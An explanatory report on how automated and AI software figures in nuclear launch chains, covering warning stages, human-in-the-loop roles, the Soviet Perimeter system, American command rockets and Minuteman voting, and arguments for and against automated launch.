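# Automated software in nuclear launch systems: how its risk is assessed and governed

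## The launch chain and the software in it

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and get orders to the crews in charge of the weapons. The people, procedures and equipment that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of NC3 since the early Cold War. They process satellite and radar data, carry messages, store war plans and guide missiles. The Soviet Union went further by building Perimeter, a system to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. More recently, militaries have begun to consider machine learning for parts of NC3.

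The launch chain is the part of NC3 that runs from sensors through assessment, decision and order to the launch of a weapon. It consists of many separate systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) puts the number of separate programmes, sensors and sets of equipment in American NC3 at over 250. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

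### The stages in order

The American launch chain is the best documented. It starts when infrared sensors on satellites detect the plume from a ballistic missile's engine, which burns for the first few minutes of flight. Some minutes later, the missile rises high enough for radars on the ground to detect it. Software handles nearly all of this stage because no person could read the raw signals. The radar software has to tell one type of vehicle from another, follow many objects at once and calculate where each came from and where it will land. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the radars as semi-automatic, with trained crews who monitor and maintain them, set priorities and make a final check of validity.

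Assessment comes next, and people do more of the work at this stage. A satellite detection sets off an alert at NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace command in Colorado. Analysts there assess whether the detection is genuine, look for the same object in the radar data, and check the computed trajectory and target. If they believe the threat is real, they quickly pass the warning to military and political leaders. Otherwise, they don't pass it on. They need data from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a rule called dual phenomenology. The rule exists because sunlight glinting off a cloud, for example, may resemble a rocket plume in infrared data but will not return a radar echo.

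A confirmed missile launch may be a test, or the missile may be aimed at another country. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that distinguishing these cases from an incoming attack takes political and military context, which an AI system good at detecting launches may lack.

(Russia arranges this stage differently. By Hruby and Miller's account, an alert goes to the leadership automatically, and the operator on duty uses a separate channel to report it and, if he suspects an error, to argue for blocking it. The American analyst has to let a warning through; the Russian operator has to object to one already on its way. China does not disclose its procedure.)

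Then the leader confers with senior officers and decides. In the United States the decision belongs to the president alone. Software supplies the secure call, the displays and the menu of strike options, which planners drew up long before the crisis. To authenticate the order, the president proves his identity with a code, which officers check. They then send a short coded order to the forces over several routes, so that it can still arrive if one route fails. Crews compare the codes in the message with those they already hold, and at least two people must act together to launch a missile. After launch, software guides the weapon, and a ballistic missile cannot be recalled.

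A missile from a Russian silo needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Hruby and Miller estimate that an intercontinental attack leaves about 15 minutes for a decision, so the other stages take roughly half the flight. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences assume that the usual American decision process takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, which relays a New York Times investigation of November 2026.

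A missile fired from a submarine may fly for only 10 to 15 minutes, or less if the submarine is close to the coast. If detection, assessment, transmission and launch still took 15 minutes, the leader would have no time to decide. If crews and machines did everything twice as fast, he would have between two and eight minutes. These estimates are crude because some stages overlap, but they show why a single figure for "decision time" can mislead. Hypersonic gliders, which fly lower and manoeuvre, also shorten the time available because ground radars detect them later in their flight.

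### Launch on warning

These minutes matter because some states keep the option to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons arrive. They would matter little to a state that was content to absorb an attack and respond afterwards. States keep the option because missiles in silos sit at known locations, and a president who waits may lose them. The pressure is far lower with submarines at sea, since an attacker has trouble finding them. In other kinds of crisis, as Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

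The United States has long kept the option of launching on warning of an attack. American officers usually call this "launch under attack", though some writers reserve that term for cases with firmer evidence. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against its territory among the conditions for nuclear use. China has traditionally planned to ride out an attack and retaliate later, but the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe it as working towards what China calls an early-warning counterstrike. That requires good sensors, and Hruby and Miller record that Russia announced in 2019 that it was helping China to build a warning system, which outside observers think will include satellites. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines and have little reason to launch quickly.

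Better software on one side can push the other side towards launching on warning. Hruby and Miller give the example of AI that picks out mobile missile launchers in satellite images. If a state with a small arsenal fears that its launchers are no longer hidden, it has a motive to launch its missiles on warning rather than lose them.

### Always and never

Every part of the chain must help ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "Always/Never" mission. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, distinguishes positive controls, which make sure a weapon goes off when wanted, from negative controls, which make sure it does not go off otherwise.

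Preventing unauthorized or mistaken launches tends to conflict with ensuring that a state can launch when it intends to. A lock that needs a code from the president will stop a rogue crew, but it will also stop a loyal crew after a decapitation strike, which destroys the leadership or its means of giving orders. A state can get around this with pre-delegation, which gives subordinates the authority in advance to launch under stated conditions, but then more people could launch by mistake. Automated launch goes further. It allows a launch even if nobody is alive to give the order, but it also removes the last person who might notice that there was no attack.

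A numerical example of dual phenomenology illustrates the conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that two sensors make unrelated errors, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real attack and a 1 in 100 chance, in a given period, of reporting an attack that isn't happening.

| Rule for passing on a warning | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report it | 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 in 100 |
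| Either sensor is enough | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 in 100 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 |

Switching between the rules reduces one risk but increases the other. To reduce both, a state needs better sensors or better processing, which is the case for improving the software. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, which makes the "always" requirement harder to meet.

Everything in the table depends on the errors being unrelated, and software can link them without anyone noticing. If one program merges the infrared and radar data before anyone sees them, a single fault in it can make the sensors appear to agree when they don't. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. Some of the uses that Hruby and Miller imagine for AI would also weaken the rule. For example, a system might predict an attack from space data before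 any radar has seen the missile, or send an early warning based on launch preparations and one infrared detection, with confirmation to follow. They observe that this would give leaders the most time. It would also start the decision on evidence from only one kind of sensor.

### Who has to act

Writers on automation describe the human role as in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, nothing happens unless a person takes a positive action. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the process needs no action from a person, and nobody can stop it.

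Whether an officer must approve a launch or can only veto it matters a great deal in a crisis, when he may be confused, dead or cut off from his communications. If he doesn't respond, the launch is blocked where his approval is required but goes ahead where he has only a veto.

It also makes little sense to ask whether "the system" has a human in the loop, since the answer can differ from stage to stage. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command responsible for defending North America, argued before Congress for a human on the loop rather than in it for detecting nuclear missiles, so as to gain the speed of machines. He was talking about warning and not about launch. Perimeter, too, is semi-automated, and Hruby and Miller report a wide belief that it needs a person's authorisation before it launches anything. A chain can keep a person at the last step and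 still have nobody in it who has independently checked the warning on which that person acts. (Whether a person with the formal power to refuse would in practice refuse a machine's conclusion is a separate matter.)

### Fixed rules, trained models and general AI

People often confuse how much authority a program has with what kind of program it is. Launch authority is the power to cause a launch without a further decision by anyone else. A few lines of if-then code can have that authority, and a very capable AI system can have none.

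One job in the warning stage is to tell whether an object tracked by radar is a missile. With fixed-rule automation, engineers write down the conditions for calling it one, such as a minimum speed and a certain kind of arc. Autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power stations also use fixed rules. Such a program does the same thing every time, and people can read it line by line, but it fails in conditions for which nobody wrote a rule.

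A trained specialised model does the same job using rules learned from data. Engineers feed it many labelled examples of missiles and non-missiles, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a model for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Such a model gives only a probability, and it can be badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data. Often nobody can explain why it gave a particular answer. The lack of real training data is a severe problem for nuclear warning. There are recordings of missile tests, but none of a nuclear missile attack and very few of a warning system failing, so engineers have to fill the gap with simulations built on their own assumptions.

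General AI covers systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The term does not imply human-level ability. A user could give such a model the radar track, the day's intelligence reports and a question in plain English, and get back a fluent assessment or a list of recommended responses. This breadth makes general AI attractive, but it also makes the range of possible outputs much harder to predict, and language models sometimes produce false statements with no sign of doubt. Fixed-rule programs and most trained models used in warning are specialised software, built for one function. The Federation of American Scientists expects the distinction between models that classify and models that generate to become less clear as AI agents combine the two.

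In 2021 Hruby and Miller cited the specialists Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expected AI in nuclear systems to be mostly rules-based because the consequences of failure are so high.

### What is publicly known about AI in NC3

Whether NC3 contains AI today depends a good deal on which of these programs count as AI. The Federation of American Scientists includes rule-based systems, and by that definition American forces already use "classic AI" to combine early-warning data from several command centres. The Federation thinks they are probably exploring machine learning too, but says it is unclear whether they use generative AI. It found no US government guidance on where AI may be used in NC3, and no agreed measures for judging proposals to use it.

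Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The two accounts are compatible if by "AI" he means learned models. Even so, his statement fits poorly with testimony he quotes. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told senators that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with the AI subordinate to human authority.

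Evidence from 2026 suggests that change has been peripheral. In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work continued, for instance on NC3 cybersecurity. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August Strategic Command's new head, Admiral Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernisation and AI integration next to each other among current efforts.

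A more concrete sign came in September, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to merge satellite images, radar, video and classified reports into a running picture of space and missile threats. The unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. It also calls for alerts that suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treats the project as missile defence, and the request does not present it as NC3. But the warning stage of the launch chain depends on a picture of incoming missiles. Shanahan worries most about this indirect route, because leaders may not know that AI in a neighbouring system has shaped what they see.

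Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, makes the same distinction in the New York Times investigation. In remarks reprinted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), he says that nobody is giving launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House, welcomes this in ChinaTalk. He thinks that AI belongs throughout NC3, above all in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

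Less is known about the other nuclear powers. Russia has said that it will introduce AI for decision-making at its national defence control centre in Moscow, according to Hruby and Miller. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Without better information, rivals guess at each other's capabilities. The Chinese researchers who put Washington's decision time at 15 to 30 minutes imagine AI cutting it to 90 seconds or less. No one has demonstrated this capability, but planners in Beijing may still prepare for it.

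Vaddi calls the way in which each military integrates AI "a well-kept secret". Testimony, procurement notices and the recollections of former officials establish that software shapes nuclear warning and that no government admits to letting it decide on a launch. They do not reveal which program does what, what data went into it or how often it errs. An assessor with access to a particular system can find out more, and has these questions to answer:

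1. What can the software bring about without a further human decision, and who switches that authority on?
2. What does the state hope to gain from it, and could it get the same by other means?
3. How have automated warnings gone wrong before, and could this system fail in the same way?
4. How likely is a wrongful launch, meaning one in response to an attack that did not happen, or one that no authorised person ordered?
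5. How much can testing prove about software whose real occasion has never arisen?
6. Could the people in the chain really stop a launch, with the minutes and the information that they would have?
7. Is a narrow program with launch authority more dangerous than a far more capable general AI without it?
8. Which laws and military rules bind the system?
9. What has the state promised other states about it, and could anyone check?

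## How much authority the software has: Perimeter and other systems

The first of the nine questions, about authority, is easy to settle for most of the launch chain, because a program that tracks missiles or relays messages cannot launch anything. It is harder for systems meant to work after an attack has begun, when the people who would normally decide may be dead. Writers tend to call these systems "automatic" or "doomsday machines". Neither label tells an assessor whether anyone still has to decide, so it is better to put five narrower questions to each system:

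1. Who switches it on? Find the last human act without which no launch can follow, and check whether that person acts before or after there is evidence of an attack.
2. What does it sense? List every input, and what else could produce the same reading.
3. What does it do by itself? Trace the steps from input to launch and mark each one at which a person has to act.
4. Who can stop it? Name the person, the means, and the last moment at which it would still work.
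5. What happens if communications fall silent? Cut each link in turn, on paper, and follow what the system does next.

A person who can veto a launch only over a cable loses that power if the cable is destroyed, so an assessor has to check again who could stop a launch with the links cut. The timing of each decision also matters, because an officer who acts after a bomb has landed has at least some evidence, while an official who switches the system on beforehand is deciding about a hypothetical situation.

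### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet engineers started work on Perimeter in 1974 and began flight tests of its special rockets in 1979. The system entered service in January 1985. Moscow has never published the design, so outsiders depend on Soviet officers and engineers who talked about it after the Cold War, and on their interviewers.

By nearly all accounts, Perimeter is off in peacetime. Blair (1993) described how it is activated in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Bruce Blair was a former launch officer for American land-based Minuteman missiles, and The Independent counted him at the time among the most respected American experts on the Soviet military. In his account, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in a bunker. The message contains part of the unlock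 codes that normally keep lower ranks from launching. After receiving it, the station can operate without further contact.

It is less clear who orders the General Staff to do this. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped to build Perimeter, described the system to the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009. In the passage quoted by IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, "a high official" switches it on in a crisis. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, says the Soviet leader himself presses a button that hands the decision to somebody else. These accounts are consistent if the leader gives the order and the General Staff transmits it. But the General Staff may not need the leader. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* distinguishes the codes that authorise a strike, which the leader holds, from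 the codes that enable the missiles to fire, and concludes that holding the authorising codes seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, describes the activation as part of a wider procedure. When the early-warning system reports an attack, the leadership can issue a "preliminary command" that raises the forces' readiness, presumably removes some locks, and authorises the military to retaliate if certain conditions are met. The leader therefore does not have to order a launch based on the warning alone, but does have to decide whether to switch on a system that may launch without him.

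Once on, Perimeter monitors for nuclear explosions with sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure. An explosion produces all of these, but each can also have another cause, such as lightning for a flash or an earthquake for ground shock. The risk of a false alarm therefore depends on how the system combines the readings, and two accounts differ on this. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, spoke in 1992 of a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure, according to an interview summary released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) recounts an interview in which Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, listed a flash, seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density. If "or" is meant strictly, one faulty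 sensor would be enough to register an explosion. This is the either-sensor rule from the table in the previous section, which has a far higher rate of false alarms. One word in a translated interview is weak evidence, but an assessor with access to the design would want to settle this early.

If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has contact with the leadership. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes this step as an attempt to reach political and military leaders. In Thompson's fuller version, the system checks for working links to the General Staff's war room. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts itself down on the assumption that people who could order a counterattack are still alive. If the links are dead, it immediately transfers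 launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker, bypassing all the usual levels of command.

Perimeter therefore transfers authority only when the system is on, a nuclear explosion has occurred, and the General Staff is silent. It does not treat a broken cable as an attack unless there has also been an explosion, or transfer authority after an explosion if generals are still answering. Early warning is not one of the conditions, so a false missile alarm caused by sunlight on a satellite's sensors could prompt a leader to switch Perimeter on but could not satisfy the other two conditions.

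Still, one nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident, a terrorist's bomb or a stray missile, could set off the sensors and cut the communication links at the same time, a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier. If this happened while Perimeter was on, only the people in the bunker could prevent a full retaliatory strike.

Hoffman describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. In his interview with Daily Kos (2009), he says they have a checklist with the same three conditions: the switch, the cut lines, and seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three hold, they have the power to launch. Blair also mentions a small team, but says it carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the apparatus runs by itself, which suggests that it has less say over the launch than Hoffman's officers do. Yarynich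 saw the arrangement as a relief for everyone above them. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson, in an extract published by History News Network as *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

A buried low-frequency antenna then sends the launch order to command rockets at launch sites as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order and unlock codes directly to the nuclear missiles. Blair writes that the missiles, including those on trucks, fire without any action by their local crews. The command rockets had to survive the attack, and by Korobushin's figures their silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary missile silos were built for.

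Who can stop Perimeter depends on the stage it has reached. While the communication links still work, the General Staff can presumably switch it off, and staying in contact prevents launch authority from being transferred. Once the links break, only the bunker crew can prevent a launch, by declining to act, if the account that gives the crew the final decision is correct. Nobody can stop the process after the command rockets start broadcasting.

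A leader could also use the same rockets without any of this. Kataev described a route in which central command fires them by direct order when it has detected an attack and there is no time for normal procedures. That would be launch on warning, ordered by a human before any nuclear explosion. The five questions have different answers for this route, even though the hardware is the same, so an assessor has to ask them about each way of triggering a system rather than about the system as a whole.

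Blair also reconstructed an exercise of 13 November 1984, in which American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The General Staff activated the radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket, once in space, relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked from end to end, but poor evidence of whether a circuit or an officer sent the order, since the missiles would have flown the same way in either case. Nobody had set off a nuclear weapon near Moscow, so someone must also have simulated or skipped the sensor readings.

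### Did the Soviet Union build a fully automatic version?

The main evidence comes from a study that the contractor BDM did for the Pentagon. BDM's staff interviewed former Soviet officials between 1989 and the mid-1990s, and the officials flatly disagreed with one another.

Two of the Soviet interviewees said the automatic trigger never went into use. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff recalled that the Soviets had looked into such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped the work (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave more detail in a 1993 interview published in the second volume of *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said he and his staff had designed a mechanism in which seismic,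 light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of his institute and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, probably by then Chief of the General Staff, rejected it on General Korobushin's advice.

Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the system existed. He said the sensors would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, even if every command centre and every leader were gone. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied, "The system is not on," and said leaders would activate it only during a crisis. Kataev also held that the sensor trigger was in place and that it worked only after the leaders had unblocked it.

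The two witnesses who affirm the trigger are not fully independent, so their accounts carry less weight than two separate confirmations would. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other, but admit that this sometimes failed. Surikov was describing the defeat of his own project, which an engineer has little reason to invent. He would know that his design had lost, but perhaps not whether someone else had built another. The Surikov and Korobushin interviews survive as summaries from notes, not as transcripts, so their exact wording deserves little trust.

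Part of the disagreement may be over names. The Russians in the BDM study used "Dead Hand" for the sensor trigger alone. Hoffman uses it for the abandoned plan for a system without a bunker crew, and the Western press often uses it for the whole system, including the rockets. A general could therefore deny that Dead Hand was ever finished and still confirm that Perimeter was. The sensors could also have ended up only supplying evidence to the bunker crew, with the launch left to the crew.

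The General Staff could have kept the command rockets and dropped the automatic trigger at a late stage, and the dates allow for this. The interviewer placed Akhromeev's refusal after September 1984, when he became Chief of the General Staff. The exercise followed that November, and the system entered service two months later. This remains a guess, and it does not explain everything Korobushin said, because he described a launch that needed no one to push a button, which is different from a launch by three officers with a checklist.

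The account in which Perimeter has a human crew is better supported than the one in which it is fully automatic. Yarynich, who worked on the system, supports it, and Surikov and Danilevich both recall that a fully automatic version was cancelled. Podvig also holds that a person has to act before missiles are launched, and by 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". There are fewer independent sources than there appear to be, because Hoffman and Thompson both drew on Yarynich. But nobody who claims that a fully automatic trigger entered service has produced a document or a test as evidence.

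Even careful descriptions of Dead Hand can obscure the disagreement over whether it is fully automatic. A RAND study carried by Russia Matters calls it an automated system that permits a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. That description fits both a machine that launches by itself and a system run by three duty officers in a bunker, because the officers are not the national leadership either. As this report uses the term, software has launch authority only in the fully automatic version. In the version with a crew, the officers have that authority, and the software helps to establish when it passes to them.

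### What Russian officials say now

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have said little about what it is allowed to do. General Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's strategic missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that the system was operational. In 2018 General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned that it might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. The blog Russian Defense Policy noted that Yesin described the missiles and how they were protected, and used the name Dead Hand, but did not explain how the system is engaged or mention sensors or any check on communications. The blog adds that others think the Soviets considered these parts but never installed them.

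In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev's remark was a threat and contained no technical information, so it doesn't show whether the system is switched on, whether it has a crew, or what would count as proof of an attack. As of 2026 the public record supports the claim that Russia keeps Perimeter in service, but it has added little about the system's degree of automation since the interviews of the 1990s.

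### Two American systems

The United States also had command rockets. The Emergency Rocket Communications System carried its transmitter on small Blue Scout rockets from 1963 and on Minuteman II missiles from 1968 until 1991. The later version lifted a one-kilowatt radio to a height of about 700 miles, where it could transmit to forces over a wide area after an attack had destroyed the normal communication links.

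As hardware it closely resembles the Soviet rockets. The five questions show how different it was:

- The president or a lawful successor had to order its use, and a missile crew then loaded the message and launched the rocket.
- It had no sensors for nuclear explosions and drew no conclusions about whether an attack had happened.
- By itself it flew and repeated a recorded message.
- The launching crew could stop it by not launching. After that, the people who received the message still had to check that it was genuine and carry it out, so a stray broadcast could not fire a missile.
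- If all communications fell silent, the rocket stayed in its silo.

The system was built in case communications went silent, but silence did not trigger it. Its broadcast went to crews, whereas the Soviet rockets, by Blair's account, transmit directly to the missiles.

The Minuteman launch vote looks much less like a doomsday machine, because it begins with officers turning keys. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground control centres, each with a crew of two, and the centres can command one another's missiles. When both officers in a centre turn their keys on a valid order, the centre casts a launch vote. Two votes from different centres launch the missiles.

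However, war might leave only one centre operating, and published accounts of the Cold War design describe a fallback for that case. A single vote starts a timer. Any other centre can send a command to inhibit the launch while the timer runs, and if none does, the single vote takes effect. Under this design, silence from the other centres counts as consent, even if their crews are dead. The length of the delay does not appear to be public, and outsiders cannot easily establish whether today's equipment still follows exactly this rule.

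Suppose, for illustration, that one crew gets past the coded locks and votes to launch without a valid order, and that each of the other four crews has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to inhibit the launch in time. If these failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a single fault in the network they share blocks every inhibit command, that chance rises to about 1 in 100, and adding more crews would hardly reduce it.

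The United States also had an arrangement that used almost no machinery. Blair writes that senior American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Variants of this pre-delegation existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The conditions were nearly the same as Perimeter's, but officers applied them, and few people would call the arrangement automatic.

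All three systems in the table below have automatic parts, so the label "automatic" does little to distinguish them. Minuteman and Perimeter are alike in how they respond when communications go silent. The American command rocket responds differently, although it looks more like Perimeter than Minuteman does. Perimeter has two rows because the dispute about its trigger is a dispute about who has launch authority.

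| System | Who makes the last decision | What happens without a further decision | What silence triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a bunker crew (better supported) | The crew, after someone higher has switched the system on | Command rockets broadcast the order and the missiles fire | With signs of a nuclear explosion, lost contact with the General Staff gives the crew launch authority |
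| Perimeter with a sensor trigger (disputed) | Whoever switches it on, before any explosion | Everything from detection to launch | With signs of a nuclear explosion, a launch |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System, 1963–1991 | The president or a successor; receiving crews must still act | The rocket broadcasts a recorded message | Nothing |
| Minuteman, single launch vote (as reported) | One crew of two, acting on an order | A timer runs out and the missiles launch | Silence from the other centres lets the launch go ahead |

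## Why a state might want automated launch

Defenders of automated launch claim one or more of three benefits: it lets a state retaliate even after a decapitation strike, it reduces the pressure to launch on warning because the leader knows the state can still retaliate, and it makes the state's threats more credible because the leader can no longer change his mind. An assessor should establish which of these benefits a given system is meant to provide, since they call for different designs and a state can get some of them without giving software the authority to launch.

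### Retaliation after decapitation

Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects to happen after he strikes. Suppose he gains G if nobody retaliates, loses L if somebody does, and puts the chance of retaliation at r. He expects a net gain if (1 − r) × G > r × L, or equivalently if r < G / (G + L). A decapitation strike lowers r because crews with intact missiles may never receive an order to launch. Automated launch keeps r high by sending that order anyway.

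The same formula suggests that many nuclear states need little extra certainty that they could retaliate. If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as he could gain by attacking, he has to be more than 99 per cent sure of escaping it, and a few submarines at sea make such confidence very hard to reach. The formula overstates deterrence when an attacker thinks war is coming anyway, because he will compare striking now with being struck first later, and may accept a much higher chance of retaliation. Automation would add the most certainty for a state with a few weapons, all on land, and a single leader whom a rival can find.

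Even then, it protects only the order. If the first strike destroys the silos, the software has nothing left to fire.

### Time to wait

A leader warned of an attack may fear that the warning is false, but also that, if it is true, he will die before he can respond. If retaliation is guaranteed even if he dies, he can wait for proof. Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, fits this purpose because nothing launches unless nuclear weapons have exploded. With a partly automated system of this kind, a wrongful launch could be less likely than if a president had to decide in a hurry.

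Automated launch gives leaders more time to decide only if the software waits for explosions. Software that acts on radar and satellite data would launch on a false alarm within minutes. Even waiting for explosions only partly relieves the pressure on a state that relies on silos, because its leader still has a reason to fire the missiles before they are destroyed.

### The American proposal and its alternatives

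Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists, made the best-known case for an American system in August 2019. Their premise, as Field (2019) summarises it in *Strangelove redux*, is that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI-equipped weapons have cut the time in which American leaders could respond to an attack. The Nation suggests that hypersonic missiles could reduce the time for assessing an attack to as little as five minutes. In their article *America Needs a Dead Hand* (Air University copy), Lowther and McGiffin argue that anything that reduces decision time is destabilising, and that the United States may therefore need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The Nation quotes them describing software with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

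This would be automated launch as defined earlier, because people would choose the responses beforehand and the software would carry them out. But the name "Dead Hand" fits it badly. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, whereas a system meant to cope with shorter warning times has to act on the warning, before any explosion. It would therefore lack the main safety benefit claimed for Perimeter.

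Lowther and McGiffin's premise is also open to question. Satellites can still detect the plume of the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider, so total warning time may shrink less than radar warning time. Cruise missiles are harder to detect because they have no such plume, but software cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

The article drew mostly hostile replies. In October, Lowther (2019) explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to the subject of NC3. They still supported the idea five years after the original article, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. They asked whether NC3 would let a president decide in time after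 "a launch detection or nuclear detonation". That wording leaves open whether the system would act before or after a nuclear explosion.

Critics can point to other ways of solving the same problem, such as making sure that enough weapons survive. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend stronger second-strike forces, meaning weapons that can still retaliate after an attack, and expect them to weaken the defensive motive for automation. Submarines, the usual example, let a leader wait, provided that they stay hidden and an order can reach them. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that future AI could make the oceans transparent, exposing submarines and undermining this alternative.

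Hardened communications help a human launch order get through after an attack. They include buried cables, aircraft with radio transmitters, and command rockets like the American ones described earlier. They cannot help if everyone authorised to give the order is dead.

Pre-delegation covers that case, though it increases the number of people who could launch by mistake. An officer with advance authority can look for other evidence and refuse to act, which sensors cannot do. In a related method, British prime ministers write sealed letters to submarine commanders with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed.

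A state can also decide that it doesn't need to respond within minutes. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. If the United States gave up launch on warning, the shrinking decision time that Lowther and McGiffin describe would matter much less. Giving up launch on warning is easier for a country whose submarines can survive a first strike. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does.

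Fear of losing the chain of command can make automation attractive even to people who have these alternatives. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer describe war games in which military officers, officials and academics from around the world managed a tense crisis where cyber attacks could reach NC3. Some players who feared losing command of their weapons chose to automate launch. Their fear was reasonable, since many groups that had a way into the enemy's NC3 used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

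A war game can show that a motive arises, but not how often real governments would act on it, because players do not have to live with the result. The players' remedy is also flawed, because an enemy who can break into the communications may be able to break into the launch software too, and then either block a real retaliation or cause a false one.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Besides the defensive aims of retaliation and patience, a state might automate launch to coerce other states, using threats to stop them from acting or to make them change course. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the target may not believe the threat. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence.

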